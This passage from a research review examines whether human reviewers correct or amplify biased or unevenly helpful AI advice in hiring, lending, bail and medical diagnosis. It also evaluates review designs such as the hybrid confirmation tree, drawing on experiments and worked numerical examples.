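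Under moderate bias, participants' preferences did not differ significantly from the AI's. Under severe bias they were less extreme than the AI's, but this does not mean that participants had noticed the bias, because a reviewer who ignores some of the AI's advice weakens its bias even without suspecting it. Suppose someone follows the AI in 81% of rounds and otherwise chooses as they would without it. For well-paid jobs, they would favour White candidates about 90% of the time if the AI always did, and about 9% of the time if it never did. Wilson and colleagues observed these same rates.

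Thinking the advice was poor only partly protected participants from the AI's bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI severely favoured the other group.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first made less stereotyped choices. For well-paid jobs, for example, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher.

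The evidence for this remedy is modest. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded about stereotypes. The effect also covered all rounds, including every kind of AI advice and no advice, so it does not show that the test made people better at resisting a biased AI. When the AI favoured Black candidates for well-paid jobs, moving away from stereotypes would have brought participants closer to its advice.

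### Recruiters at a Danish job agency

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The CVs they see omit names, photographs and gender.

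The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men. If recruiters contact 8 of every 1,000 women and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means women and men are equally likely to be contacted, and a lower ratio means women are less likely. They scored the AI alone on its highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, taking as many as the recruiter had contacted.

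| Candidates | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the AI's list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – found in the manual search that followed | 0.876 |

Recruiters chose candidates from the AI's lists more fairly than the AI ranked them. On the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.791 for the candidates they chose, where 1 is equal treatment. Their choices therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The candidates found in the manual search that followed were the most balanced group.

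It is less clear how the recruiters did this, since they couldn't see gender directly. The ratio rose from 0.734 among the CVs they viewed to 0.783 among those they opened and 0.854 among the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. Recruiters may also have guessed some candidates' gender and tried to balance their lists. Or they may have used different criteria from the AI, which had possibly learned its preferences from a time when recruiters still saw names and photographs.

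The study gives weaker evidence that seeing the AI's list made recruiters fairer than they would have been alone. Recruiters decided which vacancies to use it for, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The AI's ratio was 0.699 across all vacancies and 0.710 where recruiters used the list, so it must have been roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. Balanced lists may have been harder to produce for the skipped vacancies, whoever did the choosing. That difference of about 0.03 could account for most of the 0.041 gap between recruiters with and without the AI. (Kaya and Bogers's text puts the gap at 0.063, which does not match their averages.)

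The ratio also counts everyone in the database, including people with no relevant qualifications, so a low ratio could partly reflect vacancies in trades that employ mostly men. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates only with others in the same job category, women were still under-represented in about 85% of the 87 categories. Vacancies for which recruiters contacted more women did not get fewer positive replies, so there was no sign that more balanced lists contained less suitable candidates.

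### Accuracy and bias can pass to people separately

An accurate AI can improve people's decisions overall and still make them less fair. Peng, Nushi and colleagues tested this in 2019 with systems much simpler than today's language models (*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, 2022). Online workers read eight short biographies and picked the four people who belonged to a given occupation. The other four belonged to a similar one. For example, surgeons were mixed with physicians.

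Some workers had no help. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model based on word counts, or from a program that chose at random. All three systems looked the same on screen, and workers did not know which one they had.

Both trained models improved people's accuracy. Depending on the occupation, workers found 52% to 61% of the right people unaided, 61% to 70% with the neural network, and 66% to 75% with the word-count model. The effects on bias were less uniform. The next table shows how much more often each group of workers correctly identified women than men in two of the occupations. A negative number means they correctly identified men more often.

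| | Paralegals | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 points | −6 points |
| Neural network alone | +11 | −7 |
| People with the neural network | +3 | −3 |
| Word-count model alone | +23 | −16 |
| People with the word-count model | +15 | −16 |
| Random recommendations alone | +3 | −4 |
| People with random recommendations | +7 | −13 |

People advised by the word-count model made the most accurate decisions, but also the most biased ones in these two occupations. The size of that bias is uncertain. People who received random recommendations also favoured male surgeons by 13 points, though the gap was much smaller both in the recommendations themselves and among unaided workers. Differences of several points between rows could therefore be chance.

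There is firmer evidence that people followed the word-count model more than the neural network. When the word-count model was wrong, they accepted its answer 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network, and the rate was higher in all six occupations.

Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the word-count model's choices easier to make sense of. They also checked whether its choices were closer to people's own, and found that unaided workers agreed with both models about equally often. But that check covered all the biographies, so the word-count model may still have made more human-like mistakes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people accept such mistakes more readily in their experiments with artificial advisers.

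An employer who compared only how accurate these two models were on their own would have found little difference. The employer would have had to test the models with people to learn which one would lead staff to make biased choices.

### Does a larger bias provoke more resistance?

In a 2023 conference paper, *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin found no sign that people follow a slightly biased AI but resist an obviously biased one. Their 459 participants acted as travel agents bidding for places to stay in New York with either Black or White hosts. A bid succeeded if it met the lowest price the host would accept, which an AI tried to predict. Participants earned more if they won a place cheaply. One version of the AI had little racial bias, while the other predicted noticeably lower prices for Black hosts.

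With the low-bias AI, participants bid almost the same for both groups. With the high-bias AI, the typical participant's bids for Black hosts were lower by about 8% of the client's budget, or $16 on a $200 budget. These bids were less biased than the AI's predictions but more biased than the bids of participants without AI.

Two of the ten places were nearly identical except for the host's race. Participants saw them one after the other, with a note that the second host was a different race and a reminder of the AI's first prediction. This made the bias about as visible as it can be in individual cases. People with the high-bias AI still tended to offer the Black host less.

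Participants had a financial reason to follow the biased AI. In the real listings behind the experiment, comparable places cost an average of $135 a night with Black hosts and $162 with White hosts. The AI's lower price predictions for Black hosts therefore partly reflected the market, and participants may have followed them for that reason even if they noticed the pattern. The experiment also tested only two levels of bias, so people might still have rejected advice from a more extreme AI.

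The bias disappeared when participants later bid without the AI. In Vicente and Matute's medical experiments, by contrast, people kept making an AI's systematic errors after they stopped using it. Wang and colleagues note that their participants saw only ten predictions and got no feedback on their bids until the end, so they had little opportunity to learn from the AI.

Whether people recognise the bias may matter more than its size. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which an AI favoured either German or Turkish job candidates, and people relied on the AI less when they noticed the bias. In Wilson and colleagues' own experiment, some participants said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them. Severe bias that matched common racial stereotypes changed these participants' choices by 4% on average, but equally severe bias in the other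 direction changed them by 49%. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that sceptical reviewers resist the discrimination they expect and can miss less familiar kinds.

### Do explanations help?

Showing people how the AI reached its recommendation made decisions less fair in two of the experiments above. Wang and colleagues' participants bid relatively less for Black hosts when coloured highlights showed what had influenced the AI's prediction. Goyal and colleagues' participants approved fewer women when they saw an explanation, even when it revealed that the AI was using gender and they recognised this as unfair. Both teams suggest that explanations helped people to justify the AI's biased predictions.

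Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the AI had failed the "80% rule", an American guideline that a disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Some participants also learned which colleges mainly women attended. Participants who had explanations then approved more women, but this only made up for the harm the explanations had done. People who had both explanations and warnings were better at recognising the bias than those who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer.

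Explanations can also prompt people to override an AI without helping them pick the right cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Two AIs made identical recommendations, which tended to err in line with gender stereotypes. One explained its recommendations by highlighting gendered words, and the other by highlighting words about the person's work. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gendered words. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

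Even so, the difference in error rates between men and women shrank. Suppose the AI labels ten women as teachers, and a suspicious reviewer changes all ten to professors. If five of them are professors, the reviewer has corrected five errors and made five new ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but fewer of the errors now follow the stereotype. When the highlighted words were about work, participants followed the stereotyped recommendations more often, and the difference in error rates grew. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore warn that a fairness measure can improve even when reviewers have become no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

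*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 48 people decided whether to grant parole, using profiles based on real criminal records. They decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers measured the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and White candidates, and did the same for men and women.

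| | Alone (8 cases) | With AI (16 cases) | With AI and bias chart (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | about 27 points | about 20 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but chance may explain the result. The last row shows the average gap for someone who has no bias and is right 60% of the time on every group. One extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points with only four Black and four White candidates, but by about 6 with 16 of each. Gaps would therefore appear without any bias and shrink as participants decided more cases. The researchers say that a simulation they ran beforehand ruled this problem out, but the gaps they observed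 are no larger than chance alone would produce.

Participants did not agree with the AI significantly less often when they saw the bias charts. But the experiment could not show whether people can correct a biased AI, because the AI had no real bias to correct. Its recommendations were balanced by race and sex and were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

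### When reviewers filter bias and when they pass it on

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare the final decisions with. Suppose a reviewer follows the AI in a share *w* of cases, whatever group the person belongs to, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the "gap" is the difference in how often two groups succeed, then:

final gap = *w* × AI's gap + (1 − *w*) × reviewer's own gap

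The result always lies between the AI's gap and the reviewer's. If the AI approves men 20 points more often than women, and an unbiased reviewer follows it half the time, the final gap is 10 points. The reviewer has halved the AI's bias, but the AI has also introduced a bias that the reviewer did not have. Wang and colleagues' bidders followed this pattern, as did Wilson and colleagues' participants under severe bias. (Some reviewers start with a bias of their own, in which case a fairer AI could improve their decisions.)

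The Danish recruiters' choices from the AI's list also fit the pattern. Their ratio was 0.791, between the AI's 0.699 and the 0.813 of recruiters who did not use the AI. Their overall ratio of 0.854 does not fit, as it is higher than both. Either they actively compensated for the AI's bias, or the vacancies on which they used it were easier to fill with a balanced list.

To do better than the formula predicts, a reviewer has to override the AI more often when it is unfair to a candidate than when it is fair. That requires information, independent of the AI, that separates good candidates from weak ones. General suspicion of the AI is not enough, as the experiment with professors and teachers showed. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had no such information because the made-up candidates were of equal quality, so the AI's preference determined their choices.

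Reviewers also need to see the candidates the AI rejected. In the experiments, these candidates stayed on the screen, but in practice an AI may show only a shortlist. A recruiter who reviews that shortlist can remove people from it but cannot add a qualified woman the AI left out. The Jobindex recruiters could add such candidates because they were free to search the whole database afterwards.

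## Can accurate, unbiased advice leave errors that fall more heavily on one group?

In theory it can. If a reviewer is biased against one group, better advice may remove most of the mistakes about everyone else and leave the mistakes about that group largely in place. Unbiased advice may also help reviewers more with some people's cases than with others'. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments below varied the accuracy of unbiased advice and measured how the remaining errors were split between groups. This question differs from whether reviewers correct a biased AI, because here the unfairness has to come from how people use the advice.

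### How better predictions can remove a lucky escape

Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, makes the argument with a simple model of lending. Software predicts each applicant's risk of default on a scale from 0 to 1. A loan officer sees the prediction and the applicant's race, and denies the loan if:

predicted risk + penalty > cutoff

The penalty is zero for majority applicants and a fixed amount for minority applicants. It may reflect dislike, or a mistaken belief that minority borrowers default more often. All the bias comes from the loan officer, because the software ignores race, its errors are random and average out to zero, and true risk has the same distribution in both groups. In this model, adopting AI only makes the random errors smaller.

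Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. The officer turns down majority applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.5 and minority applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.4. Minority applicants with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 qualify for a loan by the bank's standard, but the officer would refuse all of them if predictions were perfect. When predictions are less precise, some of these applicants get loans. For example, the officer approves an applicant whose true risk is 0.45 if the software happens to predict 0.37. Khan describes such applicants as "saved by randomness" and proves that these approvals become rarer as predictions become more precise, whatever the cutoff, penalty or distribution of risk.

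The figures in the table are calculated from the model, not observed at real lenders. They assume that applicants' true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the standard deviation of the prediction error (roughly, its typical size) falls from 0.10 to 0.02. A decision counts as an error if it differs from the one the bank would make if it knew the true risk.

| Per 1,000 applicants in each group | Prediction error 0.10 | Prediction error 0.02 |
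|---|---|---|
| Majority: wrongly denied | 40 | 8 |
| Majority: wrongly approved | 40 | 8 |
| Majority: all errors | 80 | 16 |
| Minority: wrongly denied, true risk below 0.4 | 40 | 8 |
| Minority: wrongly denied, true risk 0.4 to 0.5 | 68 | 92 |
| Minority: wrongly approved | 8 | 0 |
| Minority: all errors (rounded separately) | 117 | 100 |

The error rate falls from about 8.0% to 1.6% for majority applicants, but only from about 11.7% to 10.0% for minority applicants. The minority error rate therefore rises from about 1.5 times the majority rate to about 6 times. If the groups are the same size, the minority's share of all errors rises from 59% to 86%. Minority applicants with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 are worse off in absolute terms, because the officer now refuses 92% of them instead of 68%.

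Someone who monitored only approval rates would miss this. The officer approves 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants in both columns, so the penalty denies the minority 100 loans per 1,000 applicants. With the rougher predictions, about 32 of those loans would have gone to people who were too risky, so refusing them was correct, though only by accident. With the more precise predictions, only 8 would have, so the number of mistaken refusals caused by the penalty rises from about 68 to 92.

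Precise predictions also make a small bias easier to see. If the penalty is 0.02, the error rates with the rougher software are 8.0% for the majority and 8.1% for the minority, a difference few audits could detect. With the more precise software, the rates are 1.6% and 2.3%. An auditor comparing these results might conclude that the new AI had introduced discrimination. Khan warns against this mistake because the remedies differ. Retraining unbiased software would not help, but removing the officer's discretion would bring the minority's error rate down to the majority's.

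The gap in approval rates stays constant only because the example spreads risk evenly. If risks instead followed a bell curve centred on the cutoff, with a standard deviation of one sixth, the same improvement in precision would widen the gap from about 20 percentage points to about 22. If the bank then moved the cutoff to 0.25, well below most applicants' risk, the improvement would narrow it from about 6 points to 5. Khan likewise finds that total discrimination can rise or fall, and that it changes most when the original predictions were rough and the bias was strong.

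All of this assumes that the officer's bias stays the same when the software improves. Khan defends this assumption only for the short run. Loan officers cannot see how the software works, may not know that it has improved, and make many quick decisions with little feedback. They also never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Over time they might come to rely on the software more and penalise minority applicants less. With the more precise predictions, halving the penalty would halve the error rate for minority applicants to about 5%.

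### Could better advice correct a mistaken belief?

If the penalty comes from a mistaken belief, good evidence should shrink it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that whether advice does so depends on what it contains as well as how accurate it is.

In the simplest example, a person estimates how well members of two equally large groups perform, and starts out overestimating the difference between the groups. If an algorithm then supplies one average of past cases for both groups together, the person revises their view of the general level but learns nothing about the difference. Their estimates for the two groups stay as far apart as before, however many past cases went into the average.

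If the algorithm supplies a separate average for each group, the person's belief gives way to the evidence:

final gap = *k* × believed gap + (1 − *k*) × true gap

Here *k* is the weight of the person's original belief. It equals *s*²/(*s*² + *mt*²), where *m* is the number of past cases from each group, *s* measures how much individual results vary, and *t* measures how unsure the person was about each group's average.

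Suppose test scores vary by 20 points, the person's uncertainty is 10 points, and they believe in a 10-point gap that does not exist. With 4 past cases from each group, *k* is 0.5 and the person's estimates for the two groups end up 5 points apart. With 36 cases from each group, *k* is 0.1 and the gap falls to 1 point. With the combined average, the gap would stay at 10 points in either case.

A common way to make an algorithm even-handed is to withhold information about group membership, but in this model that keeps the reviewer's mistake from being corrected. The software in Khan's model also ignores race, and the loan officer knows it, so an officer who wrongly thinks minority applicants are riskier sees a reason to add a penalty. Separate averages for each group are not always an option, because American law forbids credit-scoring software from using race. They also would not help against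 plain dislike or a belief that no evidence can change.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had scored in a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of comparable test-takers. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only people of the test-taker's gender. Women had done better than men overall.

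Participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better. Among those who saw separate averages, guesses for men and women differed by too little to distinguish from zero. These results are weighted so that the test-takers match the population they came from, in which fewer women than men had a four-year degree.

When men and women had the same mix of ages and education, however, participants given combined averages rated them about equally, and those given separate averages rated women higher. Participants given combined averages had apparently misunderstood how education and age related to women's scores, rather than simply marking women down. Separate averages brought guesses closer to the truth but widened the gap between ratings of women and men with similar profiles. Whether that is fairer depends on whether fairness means accurate ratings or equal ones. Gillis and colleagues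 call these results preliminary, and the experiment varied whether the averages took account of gender, so it did not test the effect of accuracy alone.

### Recruiters and bankers with a fair AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues set out to test Khan's concern that a person who discriminates might use an unbiased recommendation as a baseline and adjust it more precisely towards their own preferences.

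The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. Each first stated which applicant characteristics they preferred, then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much money to return to a lender. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had returned more.

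About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from an AI that had no information about gender or nationality, and the rest used an AI that had this information and favoured men and Germans.

Professionals working alone tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices as strongly with the fair AI as without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that a fair AI did not help people discriminate more precisely, though people still overrode it in favour of the kinds of applicants they preferred.

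This is only partly reassuring, because the professionals made little use of the AI's predictions and so could hardly fine-tune them. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than people without advice, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The result is also compatible with the loan model, in which improving the AI changes how often the officer's bias produces an error but not how strong the bias is. Gaudeul and colleagues measured how applicants' characteristics affected choices. To find the effect in the loan model, they would have needed to count how often members of each group lost out to a weaker applicant. They also tested the fair AI at only one level of accuracy, about 85%. The other AI was right about 91% of the time, but it also differed in fairness.

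Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals give some support to Khan's assumption that bias adjusts slowly. The interviewees complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, so they couldn't judge how well they or the AI had done.

### A judge with and without risk scores

In the Dane County bail trial, recommendations from a risk-scoring formula left the judge's overall error rate about the same. The formula used each person's criminal history and age, but not their race or gender.

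Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for changes within groups, using interim data on 1,891 cases. They found no statistically significant change in total errors, in releases that ended in a new offence, or in cash bail imposed on people who would not have offended. This was true for white and non-white people, and for men and women.

The trial could have missed a moderate change, particularly for women, who made up only about 400 of the cases. The recommendations also changed few decisions, so they had little chance to shift errors from one group to another. The judge's decisions differed from them in just over 30% of cases, and showing them to the judge raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

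For non-white people, the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge did without it, and it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. For white people, the comparison was inconclusive. Here the judge's discretion seems to have protected the group that the loan officer's discretion harms in Khan's model. A formula that leaves out race can still make harmful mistakes about one racial group, and a reviewer who disagrees with it is not necessarily the source of the unfairness.

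Risk scores of this kind are a poor test of what highly accurate advice would do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on AI in judges' decisions and note that most tools in use rely on old statistical methods, not machine learning. They cite an earlier review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence about when overriding them improves decisions and when it makes them worse.

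### Judges who follow the same recommendation unevenly

A reviewer may also reject advice more readily for one group than for another, which is called selective override. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases for both groups, and a judge can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. If the judge overrides 10% of recommendations for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants, the final decisions will be wrong in 18% of white defendants' cases and 26% of Black defendants' cases.

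If a new AI is right in 98% of cases and the judge behaves as before, the two groups' error rates fall to about 12% and 21%. The ratio between them rises from 1.4 to 1.8, because a smaller share of the errors comes from the AI, which treats both groups alike, and a larger share comes from the judge's overrides. Judges who can sometimes tell when the AI is wrong would make fewer errors than this, and they might override a better AI less often.

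Bail decisions in Kentucky provide the most detailed evidence of selective override. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) examines a state law that, from June 2011, recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges were already receiving a label of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant. In the months before the law, about 90% of defendants had one of the first two labels, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

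Judges had a reason to be cautious. Everyone can see the mistake when they release someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can tell when they set bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. The economist Alex Albright suggests that the recommendation weakened this reason for caution, because some of the blame for a bad outcome could now fall on the legislature.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) measures how a recommendation affected release without money bail, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group. The recommendation raised the release rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants, from about 30% for both. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants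 were about 10 points more likely to be released this way, and the gap also appeared between defendants with identical risk scores.

More Black defendants had high scores, so there would have been an overall gap even if judges had always followed the recommendation. Albright calculates that it would have been 3.3 points. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the other 6 points reflect how judges used their discretion.

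Most of this did not come from judges treating Black and white defendants differently in their own courtrooms. Judges with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone. An invented example shows how this can produce a gap:

| After the recommendation | White defendants | Black defendants | Share released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 100 | 60% of each group |
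| Judge B | 300 | 300 | 40% of each group |
| Both judges together | 1,200 | 400 | 55% of white, 45% of Black defendants |

A racial gap can arise even if each judge treats the two groups identically, because Black defendants may more often appear before judges who ignore the recommendation. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher typically increased lenient bail by about 4 points less. Judges in racially mixed areas may have expected less political protection from the recommendation. But the link between judges' responses and defendants' race is no longer statistically significant once the analysis separates rural counties from the rest, so some other difference between rural and other counties may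 explain it.

To close a gap that arises between courtrooms, the state would have to get judges in different counties to respond to the recommendation the same way. Training judges to treat the people in front of them equally would do little to close it.

These figures measure leniency, not errors. Because of the selective labels problem, we cannot determine from the Kentucky data how many decisions were wrong in each group. Albright (2025), a revised version of the paper whose abstract no longer mentions race, estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

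Overrides also kept the policy from having much effect overall. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom Kentucky released before trial, with or without bail, rose only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

In New York, judges set bail 51% more often for Black people than for white people in violent felony cases where an assessment tool had recommended release, according to the local news site Hell Gate. If judges set bail for 20 of every 100 white people, for example, they would set it for about 30 of every 100 Black people. Unlike the Kentucky study, this comparison does not include how judges treated similar people before they had a recommendation, so the tool may have widened the gap, narrowed it or made no difference.

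Judges sometimes override an algorithm in the more lenient direction. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a study in which judges rejected 54% of an algorithm's recommendations to detain a defendant but 12% of its recommendations to release one. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Where overrides mostly make decisions worse, a group is likely to bear more of the errors, whether needless detentions or risky releases, if judges override the algorithm more often for its members.

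### Advice that helps with some patients more than others

Advice can widen a gap in accuracy between groups even if nobody is biased against either group. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Without help, both kinds of physician were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from an AI designed to be fair across skin tones made both more accurate, but it also widened the gap between light and dark skin among the primary-care physicians.

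Equally good advice can widen the gap in errors between two groups. In an invented example, a physician recognises a disease in 20 of 100 patients with light skin and 16 of 100 with dark skin. In each group, the AI correctly diagnoses 60 of the patients the physician missed. The physician accepts this correct advice 40% of the time for light skin but only 30% of the time for dark skin, perhaps because the disease on dark skin looks less like the pictures in their textbooks. The physician now diagnoses 44 patients with light skin correctly and 34 with dark skin. Errors have fallen in both groups, but the gap has grown from 4 percentage points to 10.

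In this example, physicians need to get better at recognising when the AI's advice is right for patients with dark skin, through training or through evidence they can check against the photograph. The remedy is not to change the AI's diagnoses, which are equally good for both groups, or to tell physicians to be less prejudiced. The experiment tested image-recognition software from before 2025, and the physicians worked from photographs, so they could not examine patients or ask them questions. The results are therefore better evidence that fair advice can help groups unequally than of how large the gap is in today's clinics.

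### What a direct test would need

The hiring experiment by Peng and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. It varied the accuracy of the advice and compared results for women and men. But the more accurate models had gender gaps of their own, so the experiment cannot show what happens when advice becomes more accurate and stays unbiased.

A direct test would randomly assign people to work alone or with one of several versions of an AI. The versions would differ in overall accuracy, but each would be equally accurate for both groups. The cases would need to have known answers and be equally difficult for both groups. Researchers could then compare people's error rates for the two groups at each level of AI accuracy and see whether people's biases shrank as the advice improved.

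Such a test would need many decisions, because accurate advice leaves few errors to count. In the loan model, a penalty of 0.02 combined with the more precise predictions produces error rates of 1.6% for one group and 2.3% for the other. Researchers would need about 5,600 decisions about each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

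## Which ways of arranging the review help people catch more errors?

Researchers have tried hiding the AI's answer until people have given their own, warning people that the AI makes mistakes, rating the reliability of each recommendation, and showing arguments for both sides. Several of these changes work by making people more sceptical, which tends to raise both the catch rate and the rate of harmful overrides. When the AI is right in 95% of cases, a rise of one percentage point in harmful overrides cancels out a 19-point rise in the catch rate.

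No experiment has clearly shown experts catching more of an AI's mistakes without also rejecting more of its correct advice. Asking for a second human opinion in disputed cases has the best evidence for reducing errors overall, but it catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than ordinary review does.

### Keeping the judgements separate

In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer and breaks the tie, so at least one person has chosen every final answer.

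Suppose the question is yes or no, each person is right with probability *p*, and everyone's mistakes are independent. The tree corrects an AI error only if both people are right, so its catch rate is *p*². It overturns a correct AI answer only if both people are wrong, so its harmful override rate is (1 − *p*)². The table shows these rates for people who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90%.

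| Per 1,000 cases | One person alone | AI alone | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's 100 errors put right | 80 | 0 | 64 |
| AI's 900 correct answers overturned | 180 | 0 | 36 |
| Errors in total | 200 | 100 | 72 |

Requiring a second person to confirm each disagreement with the AI lets some more errors through but prevents many more harmful overrides. By the break-even rule for review, two people who are each right only 80% of the time could together improve on any AI that is right less than about 94% of the time.

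In practice, mistakes by people and AI are not independent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that this method works best when people and the AI are about equally accurate and tend to err on different cases. When all their decisions are closely correlated, the tree can no longer beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. On six real datasets, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

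In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on their ten datasets. They paired people who had judged the same case without advice and worked out what the tree would have decided. It was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. (The smallest gain, on beer reviews, is too small to matter.)

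All of that gain came from cases the AI got right, where the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. Where the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that adopted it could therefore give fewer wrong diagnoses while catching fewer of its AI's mistakes.

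The difference comes from how each method settles a disagreement.

| First person and AI disagree | Right in the end, with AI advice | Right in the end, with a second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, right or wrong, while the second person had no earlier answer to defend. About 34 in every 100 cases are disputed. Of those 34, about 21 end correctly with a second person, compared with about 18 with advice.

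Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two possible reasons for the weak results with advice: people may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they may be too reluctant to take any. Let *H* be the share of correct advice people accept when it contradicts them, and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept. Then:

discernment *d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

reluctance *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

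The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The pooled figures of 34% for *H* and 20% for *F* give a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. A *d*′ of 0 would mean no discernment, while someone who accepted 84% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice would have a *d*′ of about 2. So people had little discernment and were also too reluctant to accept advice.

The remedy depends on the task. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Accepting more or less advice overall would not have helped there. People would have needed to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

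### What the confirmation tree costs and what it overlooks

The second person had to judge 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Ordinary advice needs only one person per case, so the tree used more human labour. Berger and colleagues did not test whether ordinary review would do as well with the same extra labour, for example by sending some cases to a second reviewer.

Accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, having a strong performer break a weak performer's ties was 17 points more accurate than giving the same weak performer AI advice. When a weak performer broke the ties, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with AI advice. A clinic could have junior doctors judge every case and reserve its senior doctors for disagreements.

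These results come from recombining old data from people who were not using a confirmation tree. In practice, a tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, and the first person would know that a colleague would step in if the AI disagreed. Knowing this might change how carefully each of them looked.

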